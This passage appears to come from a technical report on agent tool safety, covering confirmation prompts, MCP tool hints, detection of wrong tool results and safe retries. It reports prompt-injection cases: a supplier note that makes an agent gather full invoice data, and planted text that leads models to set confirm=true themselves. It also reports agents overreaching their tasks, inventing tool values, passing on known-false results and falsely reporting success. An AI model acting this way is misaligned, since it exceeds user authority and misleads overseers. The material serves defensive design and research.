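Some tasks do not suit the two-model design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes tasks whose necessary steps are in untrusted data. If an employee asks the agent to follow a supplier's emailed instructions for correcting an invoice, the privileged model cannot plan the work without reading the email.

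### Lost usefulness and extra work

ASD's ACSC recommends putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. It advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data. An agent that can pay invoices by itself would probably not meet these conditions. A company following this advice could let the agent prepare payments and have an employee send them. It could also start the agent with narrow access and expand that access as the company gained experience.

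The main argument for strict limits is that they work even if the operator hasn't predicted the attack. A daily cap on payments limits the loss whether the cause is a poisoned definition, a stolen password or a misplaced decimal point. A scanner helps only if it recognises the particular problem.

Limits also block legitimate work, and somebody has to maintain them. If the exchange-rate service moves to a new address, the converter will stop working until an administrator updates the list. Each new supplier needs an entry before the agent can pay it. A company with ten agents and 20 tools for each has 200 sets of permissions to review. Under that workload, people may grant broad access, as the company in the purchasing scenario did to reduce friction. A moderate limit is better if employees would switch off a strict one.

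The sensible limits to start with are therefore those that prevent the largest losses for the least work. For the invoice agent, those are the supplier list, the payment cap and the restrictions on the converter's network traffic. A design like CaMeL takes more work and is most useful when an agent has to combine private data with outsiders' text and act on the result.

Currency conversion may not need an agent's tool. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, and an ordinary program can multiply an amount by the day's official rate. The model would have no third-party tool definition to read, and the company's programmers could inspect the calculation.

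## Deciding which tool calls need confirmation

Even with strict limits on access, an agent can make a permitted call that is wrong. If the invoice agent pays an approved supplier $1,818.18 instead of the correct $2,200, the payment still passes the account check and stays under the daily cap. Confirmation adds a last check, in which the user, a second model or an ordinary program reviews a particular call before it runs. Nobody can check every call carefully, so the operator has to choose which ones need confirmation.

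Confirmation is usually required for calls that change something, but not for calls that only read. An agent that looks up the wrong invoice can look again, but it may not be able to undo a payment to the wrong account, a deleted record or a sent email. Most wrong reads do their damage through a later change, so checking the change can catch both kinds of error. The exception is a read that leaks data. For example, searching with an outside developer's tool sends the query to that developer.

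### SABER

Cuadron and colleagues measured how much more the changing calls matter. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, later a poster at an ICLR 2026 workshop, used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent calls tools to serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. For each run, they counted the calls that changed something and the calls that did not, and compared both counts with those of a successful run of the same task. They then fitted a logistic regression:

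ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂

Here p is the probability of success, d₁ is the number of changing calls that are extra or missing, and d₂ is the number of other calls that are extra or missing. Each extra or missing changing call multiplies the odds of success by e^b₁, the odds ratio. The table gives the odds ratios per call.

| Model | Airline, changing | Airline, other | Retail, changing | Retail, other |
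|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

If GPT-5 had an 80% chance of completing an airline task, one extra or missing change would lower it to about 34%, while one extra or missing read would lower it only to 79%.

Part of this contrast arises because τ-bench scores a run mainly by the final state of its database, which an unnecessary search doesn't change. The regression also uses only the number of calls, not their content, so an agent that cancels the wrong booking can still be counted as making the right number of changes. The results support paying more attention to calls that change data, but the exact ratios may not apply to other work.

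SABER is also the name of the safeguard that the researchers built on this finding. It needs no retraining and has three parts, which a second, auxiliary model runs:

1. Before a changing call, the auxiliary model restates the call in plain language, with its conditions and effects, and asks the user to confirm it. Only 14–18% of steps are changing calls, so the user gets a question about once in six turns.
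2. At the same point, it inserts a short reminder of the most important rules into the main model's reasoning. Cuadron and colleagues call this targeted reflection.
3. It divides the conversation into blocks, summarises them and keeps only those most relevant to the user's latest request, so that old confirmations do not fill the context.

After the user answers, the agent's next action runs without another check. This prevents endless rounds of questions, but it could let through a revised call that the user has not seen.

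The table shows success rates on τ-bench without and with SABER, averaged over three runs. "Corrected" refers to the researchers' own revision of the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 49.3% → 63.3% | 45.3% → 62.6% | 51.3% → 56.0% |
| Retail | 64.3% → 71.6% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 73.3% → 78.3% |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5% → 78.2% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% |
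| Retail, corrected | 66.9% → 77.7% | 81.4% → 83.0% | 82.3% → 81.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 42.6% → 45.1% | not tested | not tested |

On the coding benchmark, the researchers could use only the reminders, because there was no user to ask. They also tested the parts separately with Qwen3-Thinking. On the corrected airline tasks, reminders and confirmation each raised success by about ten points, and together by about 21. On the retail tasks, success was about 81% with either one alone, but only 77.7% with both. Context cleaning was on in every version, so this test does not measure its effect.

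Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the user, including when SABER asked for confirmation. A simulated user doesn't get tired or approve a tool call without reading it, so real users may gain less from the confirmation step.

### Errors in τ-bench

Cuadron and colleagues revised τ-bench because some of its official solutions broke the benchmark's own rules. In one retail task, the solution exchanged a product for the identical product, although the shop's policy required a different option. In an airline task, it gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation, and the customer wanted neither. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, such as to pay with "the credit card" when the customer had two. Instructions lacked necessary detail in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks. They estimate that annotation errors limited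 scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks.

For GPT-5, correcting the airline tasks made more difference than SABER did. The corrections alone raised its score by 33.6 points and reduced SABER's benefit from 17.3 points to 3.1. The researchers write that gains are consistently larger on the corrected benchmark, but this is true of only four of the six τ-bench comparisons.

### MCP's four hints

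SABER uses a model to decide which calls change something. In MCP, this information can also come from hints that developers attach to their tools. The protocol's revision of 26 March 2025 introduced four such hints, with cautious defaults.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add | True |
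| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | True |

A client that follows these defaults must treat an unlabelled currency converter like a tool that deletes files. Clients must distrust hints unless they come from a server the client trusts.

When Spahr-Summers questioned the use of annotations from untrusted servers, another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all of them, even the display title. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers answered that clients should use these annotations to improve the interface but rely on "deterministic controls", such as sandboxes and network rules, for safety guarantees. They wrote that any proposal that works only if an annotation is true should be enforced through one of those controls instead.

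A client can safely let hints from an untrusted server add confirmations, but not remove them. A tool wrongly labeled destructive only causes an unnecessary confirmation request, while one wrongly labeled read-only may delete data without the user's confirmation.

In practice, few hints are available. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that, in a random sample of registry servers, 72 labelled all their tools and 122 labelled none. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found that only 3.1% of 98,291 tools on remote servers declared a destructive operation. A single publisher supplied 45% of those tools, apparently from one template, so a filled-in hint does not always mean that somebody considered the particular tool.

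Several proposals would make tool annotations more detailed. One, from GitHub and OpenAI staff, would add labels for trust and sensitivity, which could let a client require more approvals after the agent has read untrusted text. Another would let a client query the server about a specific call. Currently, a file tool that can both read and delete must carry the destructive label for every call, even one that only reads. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed both proposals as drafts in April 2026, along with two others. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July revision, contains no new annotations.

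### Whether anyone asks the user

The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. The host can ask the user for confirmation before it forwards a call. The server can also ask through elicitation, by sending a question for the host to show the user. Since July, the server has done this by returning a request for input, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer.

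For *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of both tool servers and hosts. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server. Of 41 open-source hosts and software kits, 32 have no approval step by default, including all 16 kits. When the researchers paired destructive tools with the 25 applications among these 41, 60.7% of the pairs required no human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications lowered the share to 47.5%. Both percentages describe possible combinations, not actual calls, and operators can switch approval on.

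Some servers seem to have a confirmation step that the model can complete by itself, because the tool runs if the call contains `confirm=true` and the model writes the call. In tests with instructions planted in a tool result, Yao and colleagues found that models set this flag even when the planted text did not mention it. Elicitation, in which the server asks the user a question through the host, can also fail. Of 168 destructive tools that elicit by default, 130 could run without a human answer if the host was unable to show the question.

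If every host asked for confirmation before any call not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4% for the tools in the main sample. But they would also ask about 82.6% of pairs with harmless tools, up from 32.5%, and people who get too many questions stop reading them.

### What a reviewer needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval that looks safe because the facts that make it unsafe are several steps earlier. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename is ordinary, so the request gives no reason to refuse.

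The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked to the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

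Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of linking the facts is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. They knew that judging requests was their task, so they may have paid more attention than an employee with other work to finish.

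### Approval without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had an outside vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

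A classifier model that reviews each call in place of the user blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic, which sells the product, published the study to explain why it was making this "auto mode" the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage their own projects. Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the classifier still let 11% through.

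*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve tool calls out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, and not only out of trust. Many people eventually turn confirmation prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming files. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that did not make the action's effect clear. For example, a prompt to run a setup script does not list what the script will delete.

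People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan contains more to disagree with, so the difference does not directly measure attention. And an employee who approves a plan to convert and pay an invoice has not yet seen the amount.

### Every call, risky calls or a sandbox

Asking users to confirm every call can work for a short time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve or deny each action blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching ones. They did far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment,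 perhaps because they made only 18 decisions, all described in plain language.

In a second group, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven unwanted actions, but users approved 46% of them. A third group set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only 39.6% of unwanted actions. Yan counted any action outside the task as unwanted, so some participants may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

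Requiring approval only for risky calls means people don't have to review most of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which reads run without checks, as do edits inside the project folder, which a developer can later review and reverse. A classifier checks all other calls. In tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses examined, it correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the robotics company Nuro built a similar filter that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack.

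A sandbox needs no approvals, so it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. It is the best choice for work whose effects stay inside it, such as editing a copy of some files. But a payment has to take effect outside the sandbox, and restricting access to files or network addresses can't ensure that the amount is correct.

### The invoice agent's payment step

The company can trust the hints on the invoice reader and the payment tool because its own programmers wrote both. It should ignore any reassuring hint on the converter. The invoice reader can run without confirmation, and so can the converter if a sandbox restricts it and it receives only amounts and currency codes. A payment is hard to reverse and unsafe to repeat, so it needs a check.

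With 50 invoices a day, an employee would have to answer 150 confirmation requests if every call needed one, or 50 if only payments did. The company could instead require confirmation only for payments above 2,000 dollars, first payments to a supplier, and payments to a recently changed account. If that leaves eight payments a day, an employee can compare each one with its invoice.

The first of these rules misses the faulty converter's error. The correct payment of 2,200 dollars would require approval, but the wrong amount of 1,818.18 dollars does not. The rule depends on a figure from the tool whose mistakes it should catch. The company should therefore set the limit in the invoice's currency, for example at 1,500 euros, and apply it to the invoice amount before any conversion.

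The employee also needs more information than the question "Pay 1,818.18 dollars to this supplier?" provides, because both the supplier and the account are correct. The screen should show the original 2,000 euros, the rate implied by the payment (0.91 dollars per euro) and the day's official rate from another source (1.10 dollars per euro). It should also show whether the account number matches the supplier list.

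The payment tool itself should enforce the approval and accept it only for the exact amount and account the employee saw. If the agent changes either, the employee has to approve the payment again. If nobody is available, the tool should refuse to pay, since a late payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one. No one reviews the other 42 payments before they go out, so a program has to check their amounts.

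## Noticing that a tool result is wrong

In recent experiments, agents missed many false tool results and objected to many correct ones. Although the agent already reads the tool results for the 42 daily payments that no employee reviews, an ordinary program can check them better if the company has something reliable to compare them with.

### Kraishan's experiment with four faults

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether agents notice a fault, change their plan and recover. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel-booking service. Each task took several turns of conversation, and there were 1,920 trials in all. In some trials every tool worked. In the others, a program between the agent and its tools caused one of four faults, once per trial:

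- **Timeout:** the call fails with a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** an error reports that the tool is no longer available.
- **Schema drift:** the tool rejects a parameter, as if its developer had renamed it.
- **Silent corruption:** the call succeeds but returns a wrong value. The program changes a number by 20–60%, drops an item from a list or replaces a field.

Unlike the other three failures, silent corruption gives no obvious sign that something went wrong. A separate model then classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, based on the call, the result and the agent's next message. Its input did not include whether there had been a fault.

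| Tool result | Trials | Treated as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |

The rates for the three loud failures were within a point of each other, although a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool for a new plan. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to error messages more than to the content of results. An agent can read an error message, but to notice a wrong value it has to compare it with something else, such as a fuel level with the size of the tank. The faulty currency converter's result is 17% too low, a smaller error than any the program made when it changed a number.

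### Reasoning models and a prompt to check

The experiment compared a reasoning version and a standard version from each of three model families. In 450 matched pairs of trials with a fault, the reasoning versions were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat the result as a problem but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. The two versions did not differ significantly in recovery. The gap in noticing was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, and too small to be reliable for DeepSeek.

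Other experiments suggest the opposite. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found that the share of faulty runs that ended in a confident wrong answer rose by 8.3 points when step-by-step reasoning was removed from the agents. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models were less likely to repeat a plausible false result when thinking was on. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Kraishan's method doesn't count an agent as noticing a problem unless it mentions the problem, and a reasoning model may express its doubts only in its private reasoning.

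In another 480 trials with the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Kraishan used a prompt that included an instruction to check briefly after every call whether the result was what the agent expected. The agent noticed 59.6% of quiet failures with this instruction and 60.6% without it, so the instruction made no measurable difference.

The study has several limitations. The services were simulated, and agents had to stop after 15 tool calls, which cut off 27% of trials. The judging model's labels matched Kraishan's in 86% of the 92 trials that both classified. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule about reasoning, and the prompt test covered only one sentence and one model family. None of the six models is among the strongest available now.

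### What an agent's objection is worth

Assume that these rates carry over to a company whose agent receives 1,000 tool results, 20 of them quietly wrong. The agent would object to about 12 of the 20, and also to about 260 of the 980 correct results. The chance that a result it objects to is really wrong would be:

12 / (12 + 263) ≈ 4%

A result picked at random has a 2% chance of being wrong. That chance is roughly twice as high when the agent objects to the result, and falls only to 1.1% when it doesn't. Someone who investigated every objection would examine about 23 results for each wrong one they found, and would still miss eight wrong results. The 95% interval for correct results puts the number of false alarms between about 170 and 360.

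An operator therefore shouldn't treat the lack of an objection from the agent as evidence that a result is right. When the agent does object, it makes more sense to start an automatic check than to send every objection to a person. The number of objections to one tool may be more informative than any single objection. If a converter were wrong all day, the agent would object to about 29 of 50 results, compared with about 13 on a normal day.

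### Warnings that did help

In an older experiment, a short warning helped models deal with a faulty calculator. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems along with the calculator's output, in which a digit was changed, digits were added or removed, or the sign was reversed. The models often copied the wrong answer, even on problems they could solve without a calculator. When models reasoned step by step, warning them that the tool could be wrong and asking them to verify its output raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%.

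Kraishan suggests that the results differ because the earlier models judged a single output on request, while the agents had to notice a problem during a task. The type of information probably matters too, since a model can redo a multiplication but cannot work out today's exchange rate. The instructions also differed. Sun and colleagues told the models that the tool made mistakes, whereas Kraishan's prompt only asked whether the result matched expectations.

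Warnings can still help some current agents. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They replaced the relevant part of each result with something false. When the false content was plausible, agents repeated it in 68.0% of web-search tasks, 40.1% of summaries and 35.5% of calculations. Telling agents to verify results lowered these rates for all three tools and mostly preserved accuracy when the results were correct. These tasks were shorter than Kraishan's, so the agents had less of a plan to track.

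Even when a model had answered a question correctly without searching, it adopted the plausible false search result 56.4% of the time. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the false search results. According to *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), persistently misleading tool results can leave an agent worse off than having no tool results at all.

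### Noticing without correcting

An agent that notices an error may still pass it on to the user. In some of the reasoning that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent questioned a result and even stated the correct value, but it then gave the user the false one without a warning.

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with records from real e-commerce workflows. The researchers stopped each workflow at one of 167 points, inserted a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit error, and had ten recent models continue from there. The models completed 72–83% of tasks with the correct value but only 28–40% with the wrong one. They noticed the wrong value in 21–34% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 noticed it most often. These rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because *RITE* counted an agent as noticing a problem only if it also did something about it.

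Models noticed wrong numbers most often, in 34% of cases. They noticed only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow, perhaps because such a value looks wrong only in context. Zhang and colleagues also made three models consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. This separate step helped the models notice errors more than it helped them complete tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more tasks than before. A model may overlook a line in the prompt more easily than a required step, but neither ensures that it then uses the right value.

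### Ignored and invented results

An agent can also be too suspicious and ignore a correct result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The tools returned made-up values that differed from what a model would probably remember, and the model had to report the tool's value. The table gives the results for four models.

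| Model | Used the result properly | Did not call the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

For most models, the main problem was that they didn't call the tool. Two models that Soni left out of the ranking made no valid tool calls on these tasks but still attributed plausible values to a tool in some answers. An operator can detect this by comparing the answer with the call log.

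Models ignored tool results most often in finance, with a median of 12.2%, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that share prices and similar figures the models remember compete with those the tool returns. An agent might likewise use an exchange rate from its training data instead of the current one.

In ToolFailBench, a model errs by distrusting the tool, while in Kraishan's experiment it errs by failing to object to a corrupted value. An operator who adds a warning to the prompt should therefore test it on correct tool results as well as faulty ones. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, warnings led the smaller models to reject many correct answers.

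### Tools that behave well at first

A tool's past good behaviour is weak evidence that its next call will be safe. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,970 test episodes in which an agent tries an unfamiliar tool three times and then proposes a final call. In the malicious episodes, the tool behaves plausibly during the trials and does harm only on the final call. Each malicious episode has a closely matched safe version. A defence sees the record and must allow or reject the final call.

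| Defence | Harmful calls allowed | Safe calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ToolShield, GuardAgent and a general model as judge | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| VISTA-Guard, trained on similar episodes | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| VISTA-Guard, on unfamiliar kinds of tools | 2.4% | 25.5% |

VISTA-Guard, the researchers' own system, uses a program to count warnings, mismatched identifiers and other inconsistencies in the trial calls, and a trained model to score them together with the details of the proposed call. The record of the trial calls was essential, since a version that was given only the proposed call rejected 89% of safe calls.

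The episodes were constructed, and some of the malicious tools left clear evidence. In the main example, two of the three trial calls had already revealed inconsistent data. VISTA-Guard would have much less evidence against a tool that left no such traces. False alarms are also a problem with unfamiliar tools. If 20 of 1,000 calls to such tools were harmful, VISTA-Guard would stop nearly all of them but also reject about 250 safe ones.

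### Format checks, learned rules and monitors

Kraishan recommends validating values when they enter the agent's context. If a program rejects a wrong exchange rate before the model sees it, the agent can't save that rate in its notes and use it the next day.

The simplest program checks only the format, for example that an amount is a number and that no field is missing. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, went further by learning rules from records of tools that worked normally. Their program looks for properties that held every time, such as:

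- a field that was always present;
- a price that was always above zero;
- a status that was always one of a few words;
- a number y that always followed from another number x by the same formula, y = αx + β.

If a later result breaks a rule, the monitor attaches a note, and the agent decides how to respond. On a benchmark with plausible-looking faults, the learned rules caught 79.6% of faults and raised a false alarm on 1.39% of correct results. An earlier version that checked only the format caught 55% of faults and raised a false alarm on 18% of correct results.

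Those faults may have been especially easy for the rules to catch. The researchers therefore had new faults written from a list of real incidents by someone who had not seen what kinds of rules the monitor used. The monitor caught only about 46% of these. It found 25 of 30 errors in structured values, such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. The next table applies the various rates to 1,000 results, 20 of which are wrong.

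| Source of the alert | Wrong results flagged | Correct results flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, in Kraishan's experiment | 12 | 263 | 4% |
| Format check | 11 | 176 | 6% |
| Learned rules, benchmark faults | 16 | 14 | 54% |
| Learned rules, faults based on incidents | 9 | 14 | 40% |

The rates come from different tests, so small differences mean little. But the learned rules raise far fewer false alarms, which makes them much more practical, even though they might miss half of the errors.

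Some monitors check the agent's answer instead of the tool. Kaynar and colleagues used one that looks for the answer's main figures in the tool results and recalculates totals, while a second model watches the agent's steps. It reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs with a fault. An earlier version asked a model whether the answer was made up, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. Even the better monitor would accept the underpayment, because 1,818.18 dollars appears in the converter's output.

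### Catching the wrong exchange rate

The converter's wrong result passes a format check. The learned rules would probably fail to detect it too, because exchange rates change daily, so no fixed formula would fit the records. If the converter had given the same wrong answers while the program was learning, the program would have treated them as normal.

A range check can catch the error if it tests the implied rate, 0.91 dollars per euro, instead of the amount. If the company accepts only rates between 1.00 and 1.20, the program will stop the payment. But if the true rate were 1.02, dividing by it would give an implied rate of 0.98, and a range wide enough for ordinary changes in the exchange rate might include both rates.

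Comparing the result with a second source is more precise. At the official rate of 1.10, the converter's result is 17% too low, far outside a tolerance of, say, 1%. A second converter that uses the same faulty data would not reveal the error. In an example from *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a tool attributes $450,000 of revenue to the wrong store. A range check would miss this because the figure itself is correct, but anyone who checks the original sales table can see the mistake.

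A program can also check the result of a payment by reading the bank's record afterward. This would catch a payment tool that reported success without paying. It would not catch the converter's error if the program only compared the record with the agent's instruction, because both would show 1,818.18 dollars. To catch that error, the program has to independently convert the invoice amount from euros, and it would find the error only after the money had been sent.

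| Check | Catches the converter's mistake? | Works against a dishonest developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | No | No |
| Range of the implied rate | Yes, if the range is narrow | Only against values outside the range |
| Rules learned from past results | Probably not | No, if the tool behaves well at first |
| Independent second source | Yes | Yes, beyond the tolerance |
| Bank record against the agent's instruction | No | No, if the converter is the dishonest tool |
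| Bank record against the original invoice | Yes, after payment | Yes, beyond the tolerance |

A check works against a dishonest developer only if it uses information that the developer doesn't control. Panthi and Abdelfattah exclude malicious tools from their study, and a false but ordinary-looking number would easily satisfy their rules. Comparing the result with a second source limits the size of an undetected error, but small errors can still pass. With a tolerance of 1%, a developer working with a supplier could add up to 22 dollars to a payment of 2,200 dollars without triggering an alert. To detect this, the company can add up the differences from the official rate over a month. Differences due to timing should mostly cancel out, but the developer's repeated additions will accumulate.

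## Recovering after a tool call fails

After a failed tool call, an agent can repeat the call, change it, use another tool, or stop and tell the user. The right choice depends on what went wrong, and the error message doesn't always show this. If the invoice agent's payment tool reports a timeout, for example, trying again may pay the supplier twice.

### Retry, repair, switch or stop

| What went wrong | Example | Next step |
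|---|---|---|
| Temporary outage | The exchange-rate service is overloaded and returns error 503 | Wait, then repeat the same call |
| Bad argument | The converter rejects "EURO" as a currency code | Change it to "EUR" and call again |
| Tool permanently unavailable | The converter's developer has shut it down | Use another source of exchange rates |
| Missing permission | The bank refuses access to an account | Stop and tell an employee |

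When a call fails because the agent lacks permission, retrying it won't help. The agent also shouldn't look for another tool that gets around the refusal, since the operator may have restricted access on purpose.

Some errors don't fit any row. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) treats a missing file as ambiguous, because the agent may need a different path, a different command or the user's help. A timeout can be ambiguous too. It looks like a temporary outage, but the service may have carried out the request before the connection failed.

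### Why repeating a call can do harm

Suppose the agent sends a payment of $2,200 and the call times out. The bank may never have received the request, may have made the payment and lost the reply, or may still be processing the request. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) simulated such failures in six services, including billing, email and software deployment. The study covered 25,930 runs across nine models, and a hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect. Each task included an instruction to do everything exactly once.

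When the action had succeeded but the reply was lost, six strong models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. They usually checked the service's records first and found that the action had already happened. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs. But when the original request was still in progress, the strong models caused duplicates in 56% of runs, because they checked the records, found nothing and sent the request again.

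Li proved that no rule based only on checking can always prevent duplicate payments. Suppose an agent's rule guarantees that it completes a payment within T minutes of a timeout if the bank never received the request, which means sending a second request within those T minutes. Now suppose the original request is only delayed and takes effect more than T + λ minutes after the timeout, where λ is the time the bank's records take to update. Every check before the second request gives the same result as if the first request had been lost, so the agent sends the second request and the bank pays the supplier twice.

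If the bank guarantees that no request stays in progress for longer than Δ minutes, the agent can solve the problem by waiting Δ + λ minutes before checking. When every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking raised the share of runs without missing or duplicate actions to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the share was only 84% even with a one-hour wait.

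### Calls that are safe to repeat

Some calls are naturally safe to repeat. Looking up an exchange rate changes nothing, and setting an invoice's status to "paid" twice has the same effect as setting it once. Programmers call such operations idempotent. A payment is not idempotent, but the service can make it safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique code that the client sends with the request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result without making another payment.

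Li compared services that mostly lacked such keys with versions that accepted one for every action that needed it. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate, averaged over four models.

| Failure | Few keys | Keys everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the action took effect | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after the action took effect | 21% | 6% |
| Timeout while the request was still in progress | 61% | 9% |
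| Timeout halfway through a batch | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Overall, keys lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The agents used them in 98% of runs without being told to. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key before retrying. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests with the original key produced a duplicate.

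The invoice company should therefore have its payment tool create and store the key, so that the model can't change it. The MCP annotation that marks a tool as safe to repeat is only the developer's claim, so it can't replace the key. Li recommends adding a standard key to the protocol, along with a way to check the status of every action that changes something.

The wording of the task also affects how often agents duplicate actions. When Li removed the sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for failures that a check could have resolved. The increase was mostly in the weaker models.

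### State checks and retry limits

A check is useful only if the records are up to date. Li found that agents made fewer duplicates when they had no way to check (13%) than when they could check current records (28%). Without a way to check, the strong models asked a human operator in 87% of runs. This operator always knew what had happened, which a real employee might not. Still, if the bank's records lag behind, the invoice agent is safer asking than relying on an empty search result.

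Many software libraries retry a failed request by default, which can cause duplicates before the model receives an error. When Li added up to three such retries, the share of runs with no missing or duplicate actions fell from 72% to 50%. Retries also multiply across layers. If the library and the agent each allow three retries, the bank may receive the same request 16 times. One layer should control the retries, and it should retry a payment only with the original key.

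For server errors, *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu et al., 2025) recommends waiting longer before each new attempt and giving up after three or four. It also recommends retrying after timeouts, but doesn't warn that the first attempt may already have taken effect. Retrying is fine for looking up an exchange rate, but it could pay a supplier twice.

An agent's report is poor evidence that a retry went well. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate payment, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The company has to compare its invoices with the bank's records to find duplicate payments.

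### Undoing completed steps

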